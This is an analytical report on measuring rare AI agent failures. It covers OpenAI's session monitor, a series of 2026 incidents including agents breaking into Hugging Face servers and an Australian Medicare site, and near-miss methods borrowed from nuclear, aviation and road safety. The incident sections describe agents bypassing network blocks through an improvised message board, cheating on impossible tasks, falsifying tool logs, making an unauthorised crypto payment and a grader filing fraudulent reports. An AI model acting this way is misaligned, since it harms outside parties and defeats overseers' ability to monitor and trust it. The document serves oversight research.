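*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by estimating how likely a response is at each level of severity. The researchers multiply the probabilities of moving from each level to the next. If 10% of prompts reach one level, 10% of those reach the next, and 10% of those reach a third, the chance of reaching the third is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. They concentrated on the prompts that got furthest at each stage, which let them estimate small probabilities with as few as 200 trials, even for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.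 But severity in their experiments means the length or repetitiveness of a reply, which matters for computing costs. Their prompts are artificial strings of words, and they state that the results do not estimate how often anything happens in real use.

Deployment Simulation can miss failures that take many steps, because its main version generates only one reply and takes everything before it from the old model. Suppose a new model tends to save passwords in a project's notes and then, several requests later, publishes the notes. If the old model never saved passwords, no old session contains such notes, so the simulation can catch the new model saving a password but can't catch the leak. The Codex test covers more, because a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, but it also starts from a situation that the old model created. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of chat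 and found no meaningful improvement. However, the behaviours they tracked can all occur within one reply, so that result is weak evidence about failures that build up over a long job.

The methods also treat each conversation or request separately, while agents increasingly work in groups. In Vaid's experiments, agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat were far more likely to cheat than agents working alone, so a forecast based on solo sessions would have been much too low for teams. The formula for the chance of at least one failure also assumes that failures are independent, so even with every individual probability correct, it could not distinguish a hundred scattered mistakes from a hundred agents making the same mistake at once.

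## Monitored agent runs and the failures of 2026

A monitor that reads each session soon after it ends can record what an agent did, rather than forecast what it will do. In March 2026 OpenAI described such a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor had operated for five months and covered tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

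The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the whole session, including the agent's written reasoning and the results of its tool calls. It assigns a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the session's end and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's rules, so its results are better evidence of failure than a count of irreversible calls.

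That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers and an Australian government website. The March figures cover different kinds of runs, so these failures do not contradict them.

### What zero alerts rule out

Take 10 million runs as an illustration. If the runs were independent and the monitor caught every failure of the highest severity, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3 per million. But OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic, and the bound rises as sensitivity falls:

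| Share of the worst failures that the monitor catches | Upper bound per million runs | Failures this allows in the next 100 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 30 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 60 |
| 10% | 3 | 300 |
| 1% | 30 | 3,000 |

OpenAI's latest monitor performed perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. OpenAI notes that this test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects, so this result does not justify using the first row. Correlated failures would raise the bound further.

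The monitor also has to rate a failure correctly. If it flagged a case of scheming but rated it moderate, the count of highest-severity cases would stay at zero unless a reviewer corrected the rating.

Some runs had no monitor. OpenAI put these at less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly in custom or local setups, or up to 10,000 in 10 million runs. If there were 10,000 and one in 1,000 of them ended in a severe failure, there would be ten such failures, or one per million runs overall, more than three times the bound in the first row. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes coverage before the summer more loosely, as "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage". The two descriptions may refer to different totals, but the difference matters because 90% coverage would leave one million of the 10 million runs unmonitored.

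A review that arrives 30 minutes after a session ends can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but it can't prevent the first one. It would have come too late for PocketOS, which lost its database in a single call. OpenAI says faster reviews could eventually let it check actions before agents take them.

The 1,000 moderate alerts are hard to convert into a rate. They come to one in 10,000 if there were 10 million runs, but that figure includes the deliberate tests. An alert also isn't a confirmed failure. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's documentation for a similar monitor it offers to customers, explains that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions.

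The alerts still helped identify causes. In one case, an agent that got an "access denied" error tried several ways around the restriction before switching to an approach that complied with it. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this. Rewriting them made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

### Two searches for the same failures

OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. This is a comparison of two searches for the same thing. Ecologists use such comparisons to estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Applied to failures, the estimate is

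**total failures ≈ found by the monitor × found by employees / found by both**

Suppose the monitor found 200 cases and employees reported 20, all of which the monitor had also found. The estimated total is 200 × 20 / 20 = 200, which would mean that the monitor had missed no cases.

With so few reports, chance alone leaves some doubt about the monitor's sensitivity. If it caught 20 out of 20, its sensitivity could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. With five out of five, it could be as low as 55%.

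The larger problem is that the formula assumes the two searches are independent, so that the monitor is no more likely to catch a failure that employees notice than any other. But a conspicuous failure is probably easier for both to find. Suppose there were 1,000 failures, 100 of them conspicuous and 900 well hidden. The monitor catches all the conspicuous ones and 100 of the hidden ones, and employees report 20 of the conspicuous ones. The monitor has again found 200 failures and employees 20, all 20 of which the monitor also caught, so the formula again gives a total of 200. But the monitor has missed 800 failures, and its true sensitivity is 20%.

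The comparison is even less informative about the worst failures. The monitor flagged everything that employees reported, and no real case received the highest rating, so the reports apparently included no confirmed example of the most serious kind of failure. A competently scheming agent would also try to avoid notice by both the monitor and employees.

Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would avoid this dependence, but it works poorly for rare failures. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged runs and found no failures, up to one in 1,000 unflagged runs could still contain one, which would be 10,000 in 10 million.

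A more efficient approach is to attack the monitor deliberately. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found several in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March. These tests show that a monitor can miss things, but they do not measure how often it does, because the testers look for weak points instead of sampling typical behaviour.

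### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in began with runs that the March figures did not cover:

| | Runs in the March record | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Five months to March 2026 | 8–13 July 2026 | 19 June 2026 |
| Work | Coding for OpenAI staff | Tests of hacking ability | Research on medical spending |
| Model | OpenAI's internal coding agents | Mainly an unreleased research model, also GPT-5.6 Sol | An internal agent |
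| Safeguards | Those of standard internal use | Deliberately reduced | Fewer than in public models |

OpenAI reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most capable. Its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same tests. It is therefore hard to infer how agents will behave in the tests from a clean record in ordinary coding, or to infer from the break-in how often customers' agents attack other companies.

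The March record was still open to revision, because OpenAI kept introducing new models into internal use. That summer it paused the internal deployment of one while it built new safeguards. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the pause but considered the underlying fault a classic one, in which a model gets around its instructions and restrictions to complete a task. This case is closer to the population OpenAI had monitored, and it involved a model that the March figures could not have included.

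The break-in developed over two months. During a training run on 12 May, an agent could not find a file and left a note asking for it on an internal service that supplied agents with software. Other agents began leaving notes there too, although OpenAI had intended to keep the agents separate. By 26 May, agents had used the same service to reach the internet during runs in which OpenAI had blocked internet access.

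People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene, according to its technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym and found the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
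- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the service and caused an outage, another alert led staff to take it offline, revoke the agents' credentials and block some of the routes they had used. The leaders in charge of the response did not grasp the significance of the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July.

The next day, agents set up a new message board and regained internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own systems and linked the two investigations the next day.

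OpenAI's logs contained ample evidence, and its security tools raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the response failed. In the formula for expected loss, the chance that safeguards miss a failure has to include the chance that nobody acts on an alert. If a monitor detects 90% of failures but staff stop only half of those, 55% of all failures still get through.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. The staff who were paged might also have made the same decision as the one on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

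Scientific American quotes Stephen Casper of Harvard, who was surprised when OpenAI said it had added monitoring that evaluates an agent's full sequence of actions, because he had assumed it already did this. The March system did evaluate whole sessions, but only in internal coding work. This shows how easily a reader can mistake a statement about one set of runs for one about all runs.

### METR's investigation

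OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so up to about 3.5% took part.

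That percentage would be misleading as a failure rate because many of the 700 agents joined after reading what others had posted, so they were not independent cases. Someone estimating how often such attacks begin would have to count this as one event.

An ordinary average would not have revealed the attack either. If OpenAI had added these 700 runs to 10 million monitored coding runs, the share of runs that involved an attack would have been 0.007%. The number of runs rated at the highest severity would have been a better signal, because it could have gone from zero to several hundred. Usage statistics like Anthropic's would not have changed, because they come from a sample of customers' tool calls, which excludes a developer's internal tests.

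The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and had quickly found a way to produce the expected answers by cheating. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they looked for ways to disguise the cheating. According to OpenAI, disguising it gained them nothing because its version of the scorer did not make that check.

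METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded tool activity in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that these were all small tests that were easy to spot, and that the investigators saw no successful edits to the original transcripts. Agents also rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. The falsification therefore did little damage to the evidence in this case, but the finding affects every statistic computed from agents' logs, because analysts can no longer assume that a log is a neutral record. METR has since argued that companies should protect their observation tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

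For the investigation, three people worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier training runs, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. Because there was so much text, the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

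One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong also pointed out that the investigators could not experiment on the model behind about 95% of the activity, because they had no access to it. Another argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR back.

METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. It states that the report discloses any important removals by OpenAI, but it also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting decisions. The investigators read raw messages and reasoning, so the report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, though it is much weaker evidence of how unusual that week was.

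### The Medicare portal and the other published cases

On 19 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public information. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

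Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first looked at it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

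OpenAI had recorded the run but found the breach only in a later review of billions of training and evaluation runs. One run among billions would not visibly change any published average, even at six decimal places. The website's owner could in principle have noticed the breach first, but learned of it from OpenAI.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases on a public page, including some from around the time of the Medicare breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most occurred in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first rejected its request. In another, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it without permission.

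| Event | Date | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent message board | 12 May | An internal OpenAI team | About two weeks, with no effective response |
| Medicare breach | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 54 days |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | OpenAI | Over two months |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days from the first intrusion until OpenAI made the connection |

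Some of the cases involve AI systems that check other AI systems. When the agent took the hospital data, an automated grader did not consistently mark its behaviour as a problem. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. A provider that computes its statistics with such graders cannot treat their errors as purely random.

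Other cases are less alarming. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports on the page. In one, a model invented a source because its instructions required one. In another, a model in training wrote notes telling itself to disregard its usual constraints. It did so 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent. Whether that is infrequent depends on the number of runs. If the 27 notes came from 1,000 runs, almost 3% of the runs could be affected, but if they came from 100 million, the rate would be about one in four million.

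### What case reports can and cannot establish

Unlike averages, a detailed case can show how a failure came about. The break-in at Hugging Face required very persistent models, tasks that some agents could not complete, a service all the agents shared, the absence of the usual monitor, and people who let the tests continue. None of these alone would have caused it, and reporting the frequency of each separately would not have shown that they coincided.

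Investigators can sometimes go further if they know how many opportunities there were within the case. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved:

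**(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47**

This supports the idea that impossible tasks drove the cheating, but it is only an association. Agents with impossible tasks may also have run for longer and had more time to find the board. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model, and that training rewarded some of these attempts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, suggested a similar cause in an essay two weeks later. He wrote that graders that overlook cheating will reward it and make it more likely next time.

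Case reports cannot show how often agents fail, because a failure becomes public only if someone notices and discloses it. Suppose two companies each have 200 serious failures. The first reviews its logs thoroughly, finds 10% of its failures and publishes them all. The second finds 2% and publishes half of those. The first company publishes 20 cases and the second publishes two, so the more careful company looks ten times as dangerous.

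OpenAI's disclosure framework is voluntary, and the company admits that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Outsiders have sometimes reported incidents first. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company stayed silent for several weeks.

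Publicity can also make failures appear to arrive in waves. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts that by mid-August Anthropic had reported three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, one of which had gone undetected for months. Meta had reported a similar breach, and it had emerged that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model had left its test environment to look up answers. Agents may have become more capable of such actions that summer, but companies probably also searched their old logs more carefully after the first disclosure, and journalists were more interested in what they found.

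The cluster of OpenAI cases in May and June calls for the same caution, because it could reflect the behaviour of the models in training then, the period that OpenAI's review examined most closely, or both. OpenAI has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such runs. Blocking access should reduce failures, while wider monitoring should reveal more of those that remain, so the number of published cases could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the models.

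Incident databases inherit these distortions and add another, because their entries may not correspond to single events. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in a monitor based on news coverage, combines incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in one AI-written summary. A count of the monitor's entries would therefore be a count of news stories rather than incidents.

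### Who can check the records

Most of the evidence about these failures comes from the companies whose agents caused them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after the break-in, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically. METR also called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least to review the company's own investigation.

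Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders a standing role. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

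Embedded evaluators could correct several weaknesses in the evidence above. They could count the employee reports behind OpenAI's claim about its monitor, check how staff responded to alerts, and find out which runs no monitor covers. They could also study ordinary weeks, which investigations that begin after a disaster rarely cover. They still depend on the company for access, so a favourable report is more credible if it lists the records the evaluators requested but did not receive.

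The law provides a different kind of check because companies cannot opt out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

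Short reporting deadlines help only once a company knows about an incident. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach would not have counted towards it. The breach might not have qualified as a critical incident anyway, because the law's definition centres on death, injury, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, and the Medicare agent apparently injured no one. Reporting to California also does not ensure that an agency in Canberra learns of a vulnerability in its website.

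Three of the state lawmakers most involved in such rules seem to agree that more is needed. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois responded to the break-in by asking the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact.

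## Which records would best forecast a catastrophe

Most of the agent failures published in 2026 were discovered only after an agent had broken into something. Nuclear regulators, airlines and traffic engineers also deal with disasters too rare to study by counting them, so they learn from near misses. Their methods suggest which agent records are worth keeping.

### How nuclear regulators score near-accidents

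The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how it works. Plant operators must report certain faults and shutdowns. Reviewers screen out about 85% of the reports, and analysts then estimate how close each remaining event came to damaging the reactor core.

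If an event such as a loss of outside power shut the reactor down, the analysts calculate how likely core damage was from that point. If safety equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. According to *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, they assign each failure that happened the probability that staff could not have recovered from it, and they give other failures that could have happened their usual probabilities. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million.

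The same calculation works for agents. Suppose a company's backups fail unnoticed for 30 days while an agent has permission to delete the live database. If the chance of a wrongful deletion is one in 100,000 per day, the backup failure adds about three in 10,000 to the chance of permanent data loss. The agent may have done nothing wrong in those 30 days, so counting its mistakes would not reveal the added risk.

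Operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts examined 24 of them and found nine precursors. A tenth precursor, a failed emergency generator on which the operator had filed no report, came from an inspection finding.

In the decade to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of total risk. The count also depends on thresholds. A transformer fire at one plant scored six in a million but did not count as a precursor, because the threshold for shutdowns there was higher. A faulty valve elsewhere did count, with a preliminary score of three in a million.

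The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme was designed to assess the risk from all operating plants together because a single plant has few precursors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, of which 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold and 26 passed one in 1,000. The scores still depend on the plant models, and there are too few accidents to check them against, since Three Mile Island is the only severe core-damage accident at a US commercial reactor since 1969. Agents have no equivalent models and no decades of failure data on standard parts.

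### Near misses in the air and on the road

In flight data monitoring, airlines start from complete recorder data on routine flights instead of reports. Software searches the data for values outside set limits, such as a steep descent just before landing. Because the data include uneventful flights, the airline can calculate how often each problem occurs. US federal rules bar the regulator from using data from approved programmes to punish airlines or crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Analysts normally work without the crew's names, but a gatekeeper, often a pilot from the union, can contact the crew to ask what happened. AI companies could use a similar go-between to follow up on a worrying agent session without revealing the customer's identity to researchers.

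Traffic engineers can check their forecasts because crashes are common enough to count. They often measure a near miss by its time to collision, the seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of near misses alone does not show how likely a crash is. Engineers therefore use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the closest near misses to a time of zero, which is a crash.

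Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, tested this at three junctions in Queensland, Australia. They filmed each junction for four days, estimated the number of rear-end crashes over five years, and compared the estimates with official records for similar days, hours and weather:

| Junction | Near misses in four days | Crashes in five years, estimated | Crashes in five years, recorded |
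|---|---|---|---|
| Appleby–Stafford | 2,984 | 4.7 | 6 |
| Beaudesert–Granard | 3,829 | 10.35 | 16 |
| Logan–Kessels | 2,772 | 6 | 9 |

The estimates ranked the three junctions correctly, whereas the raw count of near misses would have wrongly put Appleby–Stafford above Logan–Kessels. The estimates were too low at all three junctions, by about a third in total. Four days of video gave reasonable central estimates, but the 95% interval for each junction ran from zero to about 30 crashes, several times the recorded number.

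Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated near misses with a driving model trained on real traffic. They simulated five junctions in Leeds, England, for five hours each. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, the predicted crash rates were consistent with police records at all five junctions. This was a lenient test, since at a junction with one recorded crash a year, any prediction from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year would have counted as consistent.

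Fitting all five hours together worked at only three junctions, and the formula for the extrapolation shows how it can fail. For a near miss with less than *h* seconds to collision,

**chance that it is a crash = (1 + *ξh*/*σ*)<sup>−1/*ξ*</sup>**

where *σ* (sigma) describes the spread of the near misses and *ξ* (xi) the shape of the tail. If *ξ* is negative, the fitted curve ends at some point, and everything beyond it has a probability of zero. At one junction, *h* was 1.5, *σ* was 0.42 and *ξ* was −0.33, so the curve ended about 0.2 seconds short of a collision. The model therefore implied that crashes were impossible at a junction that had two in three years.

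Counting the simulated crashes directly gave far worse estimates, with 47,304 crashes a year at a junction that had about 2.7, and none at three others. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's training data, which contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. A simulator trained on ordinary agent sessions could likewise reproduce common mistakes well but disasters badly.

The relationship between near misses and accidents can also vary from place to place. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of crashes in California and Virginia. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking was associated with about 17% more crashes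 in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. A near-miss measure for agents that was calibrated at one company could similarly be misleading at another.

Analysts of AI agents would usually have no disasters to check their estimates against. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) studied an area with no confirmed crashes, so it tested its model on extreme near misses instead. At most sites, the model predicted more of them than occurred. Such a test can expose a bad model, but a model that passes could still be wrong about the last step, from near miss to crash.

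### Heinrich's triangle and its critics

In 1931, Herbert William Heinrich, a pioneer of workplace safety, proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a triangle, and many have concluded that preventing small accidents will prevent large ones.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, distinguish the theory's claim that minor incidents outnumber severe ones in a triangular ratio from its claim that both have similar causes. The ratio can hold even if the causes differ. A factory that doubles its workforce will probably have more cut fingers and more fatal falls, but better gloves will prevent only the cuts.

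Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, treats Heinrich's theory as a source of myths that safety professionals should give up. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* recounts Manuele's earlier objections that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation, and that nobody can check Heinrich's work because the original files no longer exist. The University of Waikato's *Dismantling the health and safety pyramid* reproduces insurance figures that Manuele cites, in which claims below $2,000 fell by 37% but those above $50,000 fell by only 7%. If small and large injuries had the same causes, both should have fallen by similar amounts. Rising medical costs could explain part of the gap by moving claims into higher bands, but the figures do not support the idea that fewer small injuries mean proportionally fewer grave ones.

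A fall in an agent's everyday errors is therefore weak evidence that catastrophe has become less likely. When an agent stops misspelling customers' names, that doesn't make it less likely to delete their records. A failed attempt to use a password the agent was never given is more informative, because the same attempt would succeed against a weaker system. Li and colleagues cite two conditions for a valid substitute measure, that it have similar causes to the severe event and that it rise and fall with that event. Most agent statistics have not been tested for either condition.

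### When two safeguards fail together

Suppose an agent attempts something disastrous in one of every 10,000 sessions. A permission check misses 1% of these attempts, and a monitor that reviews each action before it runs also misses 1%. If their failures are independent, the rate of disasters is

**1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100 million sessions**

Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, such as a misleading file name that fools both. The common cause defeats both in 0.1% of attempts, and each also fails separately in 0.9%. The chance that both miss an attempt is then

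**0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108**

That is about eleven times the chance under independence, so there is a disaster about once in nine million sessions.

Common causes of failure matter more as safeguards improve. If a common cause accounted for 10% of each safeguard's misses, two safeguards would fail together 1.8 times as often as independence would predict if each missed 10% of attempts, and about 100 times as often if each missed 0.1%. In Anthropic's approval experiment, the number of commands missed by both people and the classifier was only about 1.1 times what independence would predict, but the ratio could not have been much higher because people missed 86% of the commands.

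Telemetry could estimate some terms of this calculation much better than others:

| Event | Expected number in ten million sessions | What the logs could show |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attempt | 1,000 | The rate to within about 6%, if the company detects every attempt |
| Attempt that gets past the permission check | 10 | A rough rate, since a count of ten fits an average of about 5 to 18 |
| Attempt that gets past both safeguards | 0.1 if independent, 1.1 with the common cause | Almost nothing |

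Logging near misses does not by itself speed up the estimate in the last row. If 27 attempts got past the permission check and the monitor stopped every one, the company could rule out the common cause at 95% confidence. But collecting those 27 attempts would take about 27 million sessions, and by the rule of three, that many sessions without a disaster would establish almost the same thing.

Measuring the monitor separately saves time. The company could make harmless copies of the kinds of attempt that have beaten the permission check and show them to the monitor. If the monitor caught all of 300 varied copies, its miss rate on attempts like these would probably be below 1%, and the company could learn this in days. Nuclear analysts save time similarly, by taking the probabilities of further failures from other sources instead of waiting for the failures to coincide.

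The logs must also show what each safeguard would have done alone. An attempt blocked by the permission check normally never reaches the monitor, so ordinary logs cannot show how often both safeguards would miss the same attempt. Running the monitor on blocked attempts as well would provide this information.

### Comparing eight measures

A good early-warning measure should be frequent enough to count, causally tied to severe harm, reliably detected, hard to game, and possible to collect without exposing users. The table ranks eight candidates, with the most useful first. There is no record of agent catastrophes to test them against, so the ratings are judgements:

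| Measure | Frequent | Tied to severe harm | Reliably detected | Hard to game | Private | Main basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms stopped only by the last safeguard | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Argument, nuclear practice |
| Attempts outside granted authority | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Case evidence |
| Agents sharing credentials or communicating | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Experiments and a case |
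| Access held during unsupervised time | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Argument |
| Success in undoing damage | With drills | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Argument and a case |
| Joint distribution of severity and autonomy | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Argument |
| Time to detection | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Case evidence |
| Longest runs | Yes | Weakly | Yes | No | Yes | Evidence against it |

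Records of harms that only the last safeguard stopped rank first, because one more failure would have led to an accident. Such cases are too rare for published counts, so individual case reports suit them better. A company could make its figures look better by adding a token safeguard after the real one, so that the real one no longer counted as the last.

Attempts by agents to exceed their granted authority are more common and have the best support from real cases. Agents worked around restrictions before both the Hugging Face break-in and the Medicare breach. These cases do not show what share of such attempts leads to harm, since agents also get around restrictions without serious consequences. Companies can reliably detect these attempts when software enforces the limit and records each refusal, but much less reliably when the limit is only written in the agent's instructions. A company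 can also lower the number of recorded attempts by granting more access, so it should publish that number alongside the access it grants.

The number of agents that share credentials or exchange messages indicates how many could fail together, as agents did in Vaid's experiments and in the Hugging Face attack. A company can easily count shared credentials, but it may miss an improvised channel such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used.

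Measuring the access an agent holds while unsupervised accounts for both what it could damage and how long nobody is watching. An agent that can delete a live database and runs unattended for ten hours accumulates ten hours of exposure, even if it deletes nothing. This resembles the nuclear calculation for broken equipment. The measure's weakness is that supervision is hard to verify, because approvals are poor evidence of attention. A cautious company could count all time as unsupervised unless someone had recently passed a planted test.

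How well a company can undo damage affects the average loss, the term hardest to estimate from usage statistics. Real emergencies are too rare for useful statistics, but a company can regularly restore a copy of its data from backups and record how much it recovered and how long that took. PocketOS recovered its database because of its host's storage, which a drill could have tested in advance. Drills are reliable evidence only if someone outside the team being tested chooses what to restore.

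Providers already score actions for severity and autonomy, so they could easily tabulate how often each combination occurs. The table would show whether the most dangerous actions are also the least supervised. But the scores are a model's estimates, and the high-severity, high-autonomy cells would contain the fewest customers.

Time to detection matters because an agent can do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. The delays published in 2026 ran to weeks or months. However, the average delay leaves out incidents that nobody found. If a company has ten incidents, finds five within a day and never finds the rest, its average delay is under a day. Measuring the delay on planted cases avoids this problem, because the company knows how many it planted.

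Records of the longest runs would be the least useful of these for forecasting a catastrophe. PocketOS lost its database in a single call, and a developer can split one 60-minute run into two 30-minute runs without changing the work. Run length is still easy to measure and shows how use is changing.

### What the logs would have to contain

All of these measures require records of whole jobs. Each tool call needs an identifier for its session, another for the agent that started it if several work together, and a note of the permissions in force at the time. In their test of medical audits, Chatrath and colleagues kept a fuller account that included tool use, human interventions, changes to the system and the final result. They also propose limiting the average loss in the worst cases where a few severe failures matter more than the usual result.

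Records of outcomes have to come from outside the agent, usually from the owner of the affected system. A log entry for a successful deployment should later be linked to any outage, refund or restored backup that followed, and agent identifiers would make that link possible. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers that show others they are dealing with an agent, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. It also considers how companies that supply computing power or software services could help when people run agents without a central provider, and it warns that such measures can threaten privacy and concentrate power.

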